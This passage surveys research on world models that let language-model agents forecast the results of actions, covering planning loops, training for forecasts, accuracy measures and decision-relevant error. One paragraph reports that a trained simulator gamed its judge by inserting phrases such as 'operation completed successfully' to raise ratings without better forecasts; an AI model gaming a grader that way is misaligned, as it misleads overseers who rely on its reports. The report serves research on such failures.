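A single simulated reply does not show how uncertain it is. *Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes IMPLEMENT, a system that plays ALFWorld from images and gives its language model several possible futures. A small world model turns each image into a description of the objects and their states, then predicts how they would change if the agent took the action the language model proposes. The language model reads the predictions and revises its plan, and the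 two models can repeat this exchange before the agent acts.

The agent can't see inside a closed cupboard, so the world model samples different predictions for the same action. If the agent needs a mug, one prediction might show a mug in the cupboard and another an empty shelf. The plan would fail if the shelf were empty, so the language model could add another place to search. The world model takes the record of earlier actions and results as input, which lets it adapt to a new home without retraining. The language model needs no training for the task.

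Song and colleagues compare the exchange to *policy iteration*, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it. If the model of the environment and the calculations are exact, no round makes the results worse. This isn't guaranteed when a language model revises its plan in response to imperfect predictions. In Song and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, IMPLEMENT outperformed both fine-tuned agents and strong methods that use extra computation when choosing an action.

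Two related systems suggest the possible gains, although neither isolates the effect of rewriting actions. *MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used mental simulation to improve an agent's behaviour through its prompt, without retraining the language model. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat the previous best methods by 15.8 points in ScienceWorld and 40.0 points in NetHack, a dungeon game. *DreamPhase* simulates several branches as numerical states instead of text, filters out unsafe ones and turns the best into a short written reflection for the next proposal. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it made fewer than 10 real calls per attempt, compared with about 40 for an existing search method, and took about one-fifth as many irreversible actions.

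### Training the model to simulate as it reasons

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a single model that proposes a candidate action, predicts the next state and then writes the action it will execute, all in one stretch of reasoning. The final action can differ from the candidate because the model writes it with its prediction in context.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that revised its plan for repairing a mail server. It first intended to change the table that routes messages, but predicted that this wouldn't be enough because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks that table. It changed the list of valid recipients instead, which fixed the fault. Before its training as a world model, the same model had predicted the opposite order and kept trying unhelpful changes until it ran out of time. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct predictions in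 its reasoning from 69.9% to 78.3%, so more than one in five were still wrong.

A model can learn to write forecasts without learning to predict, a problem that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the *format-capability gap* in *Internalizing the Future*. They first trained a two-billion-parameter model on examples in which an imagined future came before each action. The model used the required format in 99.86% of cases on search tasks, but its average score was 37.4%, slightly below the 38.2% of a model trained without forecasts. For one question, it wrote only that it would run a search and that the results would give a direct answer, with a stated confidence of 100%.

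Their solution has three stages:

1. *Mid-training* comes between general training and training for particular tasks. The model learns from 200 billion tokens of recorded agent activity. For some steps, another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, has read what happened next and added a summary of the future and an estimated chance of success.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to write an imagined path, a few keywords, an assessment and a confidence before each action. It uses about 4,000 recorded search attempts and 2,000 mathematical ones.
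3. *Reinforcement learning* rewards the model for completing the task, for predicting keywords that later appear in the real attempt, and for giving an accurate confidence.

If $q$ is the stated confidence and $I$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for confidence is

$I - (q - I)^2$.

If the model gives a confidence of 0.9 before answering, its reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.05, the reward for a wrong answer is about −0.003. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is highest when the model's confidence $q$ equals $p$, so exaggerating lowers it.

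The next table shows results after reinforcement learning. The search score is the average over seven question sets. The mathematics score is the average success rate over 30 attempts at each problem from three years of the AIME, an American competition.

| Mid-training | Forecast before each action | Rewards for the forecast | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | 46.1% | 28.0% |
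| Standard | Yes | No | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| With summaries of the future | No | No | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| With summaries of the future | Yes | No | 49.1% | 28.4% |
| With summaries of the future | Yes | Yes | 50.6% | 29.5% |

Writing forecasts raised search scores by 0.9 points after standard mid-training and by 3.9 points after mid-training with summaries of the future. This supports the claim that the model needs to learn prediction before the format. The gains in mathematics were small. Forecasts also require little extra text in this design, adding 18.5% to the length of a search attempt and 3.2% to a mathematical one after fine-tuning.

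The summaries can include facts known only in hindsight. DeepSeek V3.1 was told to use placeholders for facts the agent hadn't yet discovered, but one published training example gives a musician's name before the first search. Training on such examples could teach a model to state facts it has no basis for. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) addresses this risk in its instructions for writing training examples for judging proposed actions. The written reasoning may use only the proposed action and what came before it, not its result.

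The model in Zhang and colleagues' paper also has no rule that stops it from acting on a poor forecast. In one example, it had to name the organisation that links *Something Wicked This Way Comes* and *Toby Tyler*, which are both Disney films. After several failed searches, it rightly gave its plan a confidence of only 5%, but still answered with the name of a student fraternity. A program that compared that confidence with a threshold, as WAC does, could have sent the model back to propose something else.

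### What the proposer gets back

Depending on the system, the proposer receives a number, a predicted observation or a written criticism before it tries again. Each kind of feedback helps with different mistakes.

| Feedback | What it can help correct | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Settling for a poor action too early | The proposer doesn't learn what is wrong |
| A predicted observation | A mistaken belief about what the action does | The proposer must notice which part of the prediction matters |
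| A written criticism | A misread goal or an overlooked alternative | The critic may leave out a detail or give the wrong reason |

A proposer can learn from a number that an action is poor, but not what to change. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) tested this with three language models that proposed repairs in four cases involving traffic data. The feedback was based on the computed effect of each repair, not a language model's forecast. When the models saw only the error before and after the repair, all 12 revisions kept the same targets. Five of them still improved the result, so a number can help a model adjust an action it has already chosen. Also showing the models where errors remained seems to have helped, but only three of ten revisions then changed their targets. In the web shop, a proposer that sees only a rating of 0 for one "Cancel" button might try the other.

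A proposer that receives a predicted observation has to do more of the reasoning itself. The agent in *CoMAP* (2026) receives its draft action and a prediction of the next state, then decides whether to keep or revise the draft. WorldEvolver, from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), also redrafts its action after a forecast. In the web shop, a prediction that the order will be cancelled immediately would correct a proposer that expected a confirmation page. It would help less if the proposer hadn't noticed that the order was unidentified, because the prediction doesn't include that problem.

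A written criticism can include both the problem with an action and a remedy. The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) predicts what will follow an action and judges whether the action was the best choice. If it wasn't, the critic writes one sentence on how to improve it, based on the predicted future. The web-shop agent could then choose "Details" even if the proposer hadn't proposed that button.

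But a short explanation can omit information needed for a good revision. *MoMHa* (2026) tested different kinds of feedback for a language model that was improving the program around an agent, a larger job than rewriting one action. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and written summaries, and 57.0% with full records of what had happened. The summaries probably did worse because they left out which step had failed.

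WAC's proposer has the same problem. It receives the rejected actions and the scorer's reasons, but not the forecasts behind them. If the scorer misinterprets an accurate forecast, the proposer can't detect the mistake and may rewrite an action that was already right. Giving the proposer the forecast as well would let it check the criticism against the forecast, although if the forecast was wrong, the criticism based on it would be wrong too.

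## How accurate are the forecasts, and what improves them?

Forecast accuracy varies greatly between environments. A small model trained on a text game can predict the next observation almost perfectly, but the best models still do badly at predicting what a search engine will return. Accuracy figures also depend on what researchers count as a correct forecast.

### How researchers grade forecasts

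| Measure | What counts as correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The forecast is identical to the true next observation | A correct forecast in other words counts as wrong |
| Word overlap | The forecast shares most of its words with the true observation | One wrong word can change the meaning |
| Choice between two outcomes | The model picks the true next page over a similar one | Recognising an outcome is easier than predicting it |
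| State changes | Every object has the right properties after the action | Some properties matter far more to the task than others |
| Judge's rating | A language model finds the forecast close to the true observation | Good formatting can make up for wrong facts |
| Agreement over many steps | Actions that work in simulation also work in reality | The test covers only situations the agent happens to reach |

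Researchers usually report word overlap as an F1 score. If $P$ is the share of the forecast's words that appear in the true observation, and $R$ is the share of the true observation's words that appear in the forecast, then

$F_1 = \dfrac{2PR}{P+R}$.

Suppose the customer's agent clicks "Cancel" in the web shop and the next page reads "The shop cancelled the kettle order". The forecast "The shop cancelled the lamp order" scores 0.83, although it gets the most important fact wrong. The forecast "You no longer have a kettle on order" is right but scores 0.29.

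A language model used as a judge can recognise when a forecast and the true observation say the same thing in different words. In AgentWorldBench, the test set that accompanies *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the judge compares the two and rates the forecast's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The score is the average of the five ratings, so a well-formatted forecast with a false fact can still score fairly well. The judge requires an exact match only where the history determines the answer, as with the result of a calculation. It accepts a plausible guess for details that can't be worked out from the history, such as the exact version of software already on the machine. This avoids penalising the simulator for missing information, but an agent that relies on the guess can still go wrong.

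To measure agreement over many steps, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had agents carry out tasks inside a world model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their *consistency ratio* is

$\text{CR} = \dfrac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when the agent works in the real environment}}$.

A ratio near 1 means planning with simulated observations worked about as well as planning with real ones. But the ratio compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the agent succeeded on the same tasks, and it is unstable when success is rare. One agent had a ratio of 1.27 because it succeeded on 9.7% of replays and 7.7% of real attempts.

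A world model can also predict many steps accurately without having learned the rules of its environment. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested a program that predicts by copying the most similar step from 10,000 recordings. It reproduced all eight of its 20-step test sequences exactly, because they resembled the recordings, but answered only 30% of questions designed to cover every rule.

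Accuracy averaged over all steps can also hide the steps that matter most for decision-making. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on 31 environments that performance depended mostly on a few key steps.

### Predicting a single step

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurements in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They used 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks, and described each state as a structured list of objects and their properties. They gave GPT-4 the current state, an action and, in most tests, the rules of the game, and asked it to produce the next state.

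They separated the direct effects of an action from what the environment then does by itself. For example, if a cup is in the sink, turning on the tap directly changes only the tap, and the cup then fills with water. They also separated steps that change the state from steps that don't. The table shows GPT-4's best result across several prompts.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes | Nothing changes |
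|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| What the environment then does | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| The whole step | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 handled simple on-or-off properties well. Most of its errors were on properties, such as temperature, that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. On the five games where it did worst, four of the researchers were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.

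Wang and colleagues estimated that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy would be right for ten steps in a row less than 1% of the time, since $0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$. This assumes that errors are independent and that every step changes something. The estimate also requires all ten predictions to be perfect, which an agent may not need.

Training can improve a world model's forecasts much more for actions that change nothing than for actions that change something. On the same games, *RLVR-World* (2025) added reinforcement learning to a world model and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 34.7 points where the state stayed the same but by only 8.9 points where it changed. An agent mostly needs forecasts for actions that change something, so the average gain would overstate the benefit.

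Li and colleagues measured how far training can raise accuracy. They recorded GPT-4o's successful and failed attempts at tasks and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict each next observation. The tasks came from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop, TextWorld, which is a set of text adventures, and StableToolBench, in which the model predicts a software tool's reply. The table shows how often a forecast exactly matched the actual observation.

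| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The trained model was far more accurate than a much stronger general model, but some of the difference comes from wording. Three examples raised GPT-5's score in TextWorld from 9.2% to 44.3%, though they can teach a model little about the game beyond how it phrases its replies. On StableToolBench, the trained model's word overlap was 79%, well above its exact-match score.

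The results for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are also better than an agent would likely get in use, because the world model received a full description of the starting state. That description can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. A web agent's world model has no similar access to a shop's database.

The amount of training data needed depends on the environment. Forecast accuracy in the three text games levelled off at about 20,000 recorded attempts. WebShop forecasts kept improving up to about 70,000, and StableToolBench forecasts were still improving at 160,000 examples.

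### Predicting many steps

Li and colleagues then had seven agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained world model. The table gives averages across the agents.

| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success in simulation | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
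| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Errors accumulated less than the 2024 estimate would suggest. At WebShop's single-step accuracy of 79%, only about 10% of ten-step sequences would be free of errors. But the replayed actions succeeded two-thirds as often as actions chosen in the real environment, so many of the errors must have been harmless.

WebShop was hardest because the world model had to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent could run the real search, since searching changes nothing, and simulate only the steps after it.

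The world model was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, whose attempts it had been trained on. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, training on attempts by four different agents raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 for the weak GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even the imperfect WebShop model was useful for one irreversible decision, checking out, which ends the task. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the world model predicted success. With at most two such checks, success rose for all seven agents, from a gain of 1.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15.6 points for GPT-4-turbo. Allowing up to 50 checks reduced GPT-4-turbo's gain to 7.9 points, perhaps because repeated checking led to histories unlike those in the training data.

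Untrained models show a similar gap between single steps and whole procedures. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on steps from WebArena. Given a page and an action, the models picked the true next page over a similar one 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when they wrote out the full procedure for a task, only 50% to 65% of their procedures agreed with a tutorial for the website or program.

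These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first test requires a choice between two pages, while the second requires the right buttons in the right places and order. The second also partly tests planning, since a procedure lists actions and not their outcomes. The differences between models are also uncertain, with 100 samples in the first test and 40 in the second. Still, the results suggest that a model can recognise what one click does without knowing how a particular program works from beginning to end.

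### What models lose track of

Cooking tasks clearly show the mistakes models make over a long plan. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, had six models write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, averaging about 27 actions per task. A hand-checked program then executed each plan and tracked what the agent was holding, how each object had changed and what had touched raw food.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 17 plans without an error. GPT-5.4 wrote 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11. There were two kinds of failure:

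- *Immediate failures* stop the plan because an action is impossible. They affected 66% to 99% of plans, depending on the model. Most often, the model forgot a physical limit, for example by having the agent pick up an egg while it was still holding a bowl. Models also lost track of changes they had made themselves, and tried to open an open fridge or pour from an empty container.
- *Latent failures* let the plan continue but spoil the result. They affected 29% to 56% of plans. The commonest cause was contamination, as when the agent sliced raw meat and then used the same board for salad. Models also left ovens on after the food was ready.

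Feedback from the environment reduced only the immediate failures. When GPT-5.4 worked as a ReAct agent and saw the result of each action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. In the kitchen, an impossible action fails at once, but nothing visible happens when bacteria reach the lettuce.

Lu and colleagues then prompted the models to predict what each action would change before writing it down, check those changes for hazards and revise the action if necessary. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote 54 error-free plans instead of 13. Predicting changes without checking for hazards cut its immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. Checking for hazards without predicting changes cut latent failures to 0.55. So GPT-5.4 could predict what an action would change and still miss the hazard unless the prompt told it to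 check. The method also depends on a capable model, since all 100 of Llama 3.3 70B's plans still contained an error.

### Retrieving instructions

General knowledge of software often isn't enough to forecast what a particular program will do, so Mei and colleagues' R-WoM gives the world model relevant passages from manuals and help pages. For each task, a language model rewrites the request as a clear search query, R-WoM finds similar passages among more than 30,000, and the language model ranks the results by usefulness. The world model then uses the top five to forecast several steps for each candidate action. The scorer also receives the passages, and it ranks the forecasts against one another instead of rating each separately.

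On the procedure test, retrieval raised agreement with the tutorials from 50–65% to 85–95%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the models were reading the same kind of document that the judge used to mark them. Task completion is a more useful test, so the table gives agents' success rates on the parts of WebArena and OSWorld (a benchmark of desktop tasks) that had tutorials.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena |
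|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 26.4% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Reactive, with tutorials | 30.8% | 22.4% | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| WebDreamer | 28.4% | 24.5% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| R-WoM | 37.5% | 28.5% | 38.5% | 34.6% |

R-WoM did better than a reactive agent given the same tutorials, so its gain didn't come only from the extra information. Part of the gain may come from its scoring method, which WebDreamer lacked. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, the order on OSWorld was similar: 59.1% for the reactive agent, 60.4% for the reactive agent with tutorials, 62.1% for WebDreamer and 67.8% for R-WoM.

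Tutorials also made longer forecasts worthwhile. WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving when it forecast more than about two steps ahead and then declined, while R-WoM's improved up to three steps. Where no manual existed, Mei and colleagues had a language model write tutorials from about 2,000 task recordings. These tutorials raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 45.8% to 49.3% on a different set of OSWorld tasks.

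Retrieval sometimes finds the wrong passage. When a user wanted to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays, the program returned instructions for formatting dates and times. The world model is instructed to use its own knowledge if a tutorial doesn't fit, and the agent still completed most tasks where retrieval failed. In the web shop, a help page explaining that orders are cancelled immediately would correct the forecast of a confirmation page, but it wouldn't show which order was for the lamp.

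### Training on recorded interactions

Each world model trained in *From Word to World* learned one environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes models that learned seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites, phones and search engines, from more than 10 million recorded interactions.

Training has three stages. First, the model learns to predict each observation from the history and the action. Many replies only repeat the request, so the model isn't trained to predict most of them. The training data also leaves out website, phone and desktop recordings in which nothing changed, because these would teach the model to copy the current screen. Second, the model learns from about 7,100 examples to reason before it predicts. Third, reinforcement learning rewards forecasts that a judge rates highly, with a tenth of the reward coming from automatic checks of correctness.

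The designers added the automatic checks because the model had learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its forecasts, which raised the judge's rating without making the forecasts more accurate. The designers also showed the judge only the forecast itself.

| Model | AgentWorldBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen model, before training | 47.7 |
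| Smaller Qwen model, after training | 56.4 |
| Larger Qwen model, before training | 54.7 |
| Larger Qwen model, after training | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 |

Training helped the smaller model most. The larger one scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, but that margin could depend on the choice of judge. The best model scored only 37.8 on search, where the forecast depends on facts from the web. Factual accuracy was the lowest of the five ratings across all seven environments.

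Some of what the model learned carried over between environments. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal recordings alone raised a smaller model's terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0 and its search score from 20.2 to 32.0. The model may have learned general habits, such as keeping track of earlier changes, that help in both environments.

Training a model to predict also improved it as an agent. After the reinforcement-learning stage, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that includes the mail-server repair, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On the same benchmark, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. That share counts only turns in which the model stated a prediction, so it would overstate the improvement if the model made predictions in easier situations than it had before training.

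### Letting the world model look things up

A world model usually reads the history and writes its forecast in a single pass. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace2Env, a world model that is itself an agent and can consult records and keep notes before it answers. It needs no training and runs without access to the original environment.

Before the simulation starts, a language model turns recorded interactions into a reference work called a *worldbook*. This lists the possible actions, the rules that seem to govern them and the recorded examples behind each rule. For every new action, the system then goes through four steps:

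1. The world model reads its notes on the current state and looks up relevant entries in the worldbook.
2. A check labels each entry as supporting evidence, uncertain evidence or a guide to format only.
3. The world model proposes an observation and a list of lasting changes to the state.
4. A program tests the changes on a copy of the state and saves them only if they fit the known rules.

The saved state matters when an action has no visible result. Deleting a file in a terminal usually prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. A model that only rereads past observations may not account for the deletion. Trace2Env records the deletion when it happens, and treats anything it has not recorded as unknown rather than absent.

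The labels in step 2 separate facts about how an environment behaves from facts about one occasion. In the web shop, recordings of other customers could show that "Cancel" takes effect immediately, and the world model should use that. The same recordings might show a lamp as the first order, but that is irrelevant to the current customer.

Trace2Env's forecasts scored higher than an ordinary prompted world model's on all five of AgentWorldBench's ratings across seven environments, including terminals, websites and phones. In two other environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, more of the actions agents chose in simulation remained valid in the real environment. Trace2Env's worldbook stays fixed during use, whereas WorldEvolver also learns from mismatches between its forecasts and real observations.

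### Writing the world model as a program

If the rules of an environment can be written down, a language model can turn them into a program once, and that program can then make every forecast. Schwoebel and colleagues accept such a program only if it has the right form, runs safely and never breaks stated constraints. A second language model can also review it.

A program that predicts single steps correctly also predicts twenty in a row correctly, whereas a language model can make a new mistake at each step. If the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and errors are independent, it predicts $t$ steps perfectly with probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. In three small simulated worlds, programs written by a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 exactly reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps. The same model reproduced none of them when it predicted each step itself.

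Schwoebel and colleagues then tested how this affected decisions. In one of the worlds, an agent manages a software project for 12 steps. Its score is the work shipped, minus the number of bugs and half the "debt" left by hurried work. A planner tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed length in its world model, then took the first action of the best sequence in the real simulation.

| How the agent chose its actions | Steps ahead | Score | Planning time |
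|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead through the program | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Lookahead through the real rules | 3 | 7.5 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Reactive rule | None | 5.0 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Random actions | None | 3.8 | Not given |
| Lookahead through the language model | 2 | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the language model's forecasts was worse than acting at random, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inaccurate forecasts. The language model was so slow that the planner searched only two steps ahead, instead of the three it searched with the program. And when the planner couldn't read the model's reply, it assumed that the action would change nothing. Schwoebel and colleagues concede that the score of zero therefore reflects both false and unreadable forecasts. The test also used a small model, so a stronger one might have done much better.

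The program's advantage depends on the language model being given the rules. When the model had to work them out from recorded steps, its programs answered 43% of test questions correctly, compared with 100% when it had the rules in writing. A 30-billion-parameter model did no better, because the recordings rarely included the situations that would reveal the less obvious rules. In a related test with 108 possible sets of rules, an agent that chose informative actions identified the right set after an average of 11.2 steps, compared with 14.7 for an agent that acted at random. The random agent never identified the right set in two of the five cases.

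The programs also become less accurate as more rules interact. With four rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's programs were always right, but accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules and 15% with sixteen. Automatic checks can't guarantee correctness, since a program can satisfy every stated constraint and still implement the wrong rule. With a weaker model, every program passed the checks although none was fully correct. In one test, comparing several independently written programs exposed all the errors, but this method fails if all the programs get a rule wrong in the same way.

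For the web shop, the hard part would be obtaining the rules, because the agent can't see them. A program written on the assumption that shops generally ask for confirmation would make the same false forecast every time.

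## Which forecast errors change the decision?

A forecast error changes an agent's choice only if it changes which candidate action scores highest. One small error can therefore cause a wrong click, even though a forecast that gets most of a page wrong can still lead to the right one.

Suppose the agent in the web shop is choosing between "Cancel" and "Details" beside the first order, and clicking "Cancel" immediately cancels the order. Two world models forecast "Details" correctly but make different mistakes about "Cancel". The scores are invented.

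| World model | Forecast for "Cancel" | Score for "Cancel" | Score for "Details" | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong heading, colours, menu and page address; right that the order is cancelled immediately | 0.1 | 0.5 | "Details" |
| B | Right in every detail, except that it adds a confirmation step | 0.6 | 0.5 | "Cancel" |

Model B makes one mistake and model A makes four, so B would probably get the better accuracy score, but only A's forecasts lead to a safe click.

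In symbols, let $Q(a)$ be the score the best action would get from a perfect forecast, $Q(b)$ the score a rival would get, and $e(a)$ and $e(b)$ the errors that the real forecasts add. The agent wrongly prefers $b$ when

$e(b) - e(a) > Q(a) - Q(b)$.

Here the true gap between "Details" and "Cancel" is 0.4. Model B's error adds 0.5 to "Cancel" and nothing to "Details", which reverses their order. If the error had added 0.5 to both, the agent would still have chosen "Details".

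Small errors therefore matter mainly when two actions are close in value. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a test of this in which a *critic*, a trained scorer, rated the real states that different actions led to. It ordered 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. It was right on 53% of the half of pairs with the closest ratings and 71% of the quarter with ratings furthest apart. It also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal actions also does little harm, so the most harmful errors are those that make a much worse action look better.

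### Moving the same amount of error to different features

Testing the principle directly requires changing where a world model is wrong while keeping its overall error the same. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) did this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid game. The agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them affect the best action: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour that never changes and an object that moves at random.

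Their measure, *decision-relevant error*, counts only errors on features that affect the decision. If $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of feature $j$ after $t$ steps and $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the forecast, it is the average over many starting states of

$\dfrac{1}{H}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2$,

where $H$ is the horizon, here ten steps. The weight $w_j$ measures how much the best achievable reward changes, on average, when feature $j$ changes. It is zero for the six distractions, and the weights add up to 1. Total error is the same formula with equal weights on all twelve features.

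Wang, Fan and Huang built 48 world models by taking the game's true rules and adding random noise, in varying amounts, to the relevant and irrelevant features. They also trained seven small neural networks to predict the game. The same planner used each model to search a few steps ahead, and it replanned after every real action. Four of the 48 noise models show the pattern:

| Noise added to the true rules | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
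|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant features only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant features | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |
| Irrelevant features only, much more noise | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The total errors of the models in the middle two rows differ by less than 1%, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The model in the last row has about twelve times the total error of the one that usually failed, yet planning with it worked as well as planning with the true rules.

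Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. Giving all six relevant features the same weight worked as well as using the exact weights, so it was enough to know which features mattered.

Small errors were harmless even on relevant features. The planner rounded each predicted position to the nearest square, so an error of less than half a square usually disappeared. The success rate stayed at 97% up to a noise level of 0.1 squares per step, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3.

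Which features are relevant depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the colour showed which of two goals was safe, and the other goal ended the attempt with a penalty. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original game but only 82% in this one. A model with slightly more total error, all of it on a feature that was still irrelevant, stayed at 97%. Similarly, a wrong delivery date in a forecast is harmless when the customer wants to cancel an order, but not when they ask which order will arrive first.

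### What the grid game leaves open

The planner in this experiment read only the six relevant features, so errors on the other six could not affect it. A language model that scores forecasts reads all of the text, so an irrelevant detail might affect its scores. Gu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o correctly predicted what a link labelled "Dosage" would show but also described changes to the page's address and layout. They suggest that such details could distract the agent. Wang, Fan and Huang answer this kind of objection by saying that any feature the planner reads should count as relevant. That answer preserves the principle but makes the measure harder to apply to text.

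The measure of decision-relevant error also failed to predict success among the seven trained networks. The network with the lowest error succeeded only 4% of the time, while the one with the highest succeeded 70% of the time. The 4% network had learned nothing about the distractions, and its simulated states drifted away from the kind it had seen in training. Both error measures correlated with success at +0.43 among these seven networks, so networks with larger errors tended to succeed slightly more often. The strong overall result comes from the 48 models in which the researchers chose where to put the noise.

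A low average error can also hide a failure on one rare event. Another network was trained on random moves, which seldom included the agent picking up the key. Its average error on whether the agent was carrying the key was 0.070, slightly better than the 0.080 of a network trained on more varied moves. But at the moment of pickup it predicted that the agent still didn't have the key, so every plan that went through the door was forecast to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Models trained on web recordings may have the same weakness. If few recordings include a cancellation, a model can predict well on average and still be wrong about what "Cancel" does.

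The measure is hard to use elsewhere mainly because someone has to know which features matter. Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate this from data by training a network to predict the value of each state and checking which features changed its predictions. The network put about 40% of the weight on distractions, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Counting just one irrelevant feature, the colour, as relevant weakened the correlation across the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45.

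Experiments with language models are less controlled, but they also show that more accurate forecasts don't always lead to better choices. *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of building a world model in five text environments. In each, an agent chose among five candidate actions by comparing their forecast outcomes. Two automatic measures scored how similar the forecasts were to the true observations, one by shared words and the other by meaning. These scores barely changed between runs in which the agent performed very differently. Ratings from a language-model judge were more informative, but they didn't always match the agent's results. In TextWorld, with Mistral-7B, the judge rated forecasts based on retrieved examples 4.20 out of 10, and the agent using them earned 55% of the reward it got with true outcomes. Forecasts made without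 examples were rated 3.45, but the agent earned 63% with them.

Forecast accuracy still matters. In WebShop, training Llama 3 8B as a world model raised its accuracy rating from 4.77 to 6.06 and the agent's share of the reward from 7% to 49%.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a strategy game where language models advised an agent. Opus and Sol improved the agent's decisions more than Kimi did, although Kimi scored higher on a test of predicting which things tend to occur together. Opus and Sol were better at inferring hidden information and predicting the direction of an action's effects. In one game, the agent treated a conditional risk of losing cities as a certainty. Opus corrected that one error and told the agent to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

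### Asking a world model for the right values

The idea that a model can be wrong about harmless things has an exact form in reinforcement learning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a model by the values it leads a planner to compute. A planner normally works out how good a state is from the immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next:

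$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,]$.

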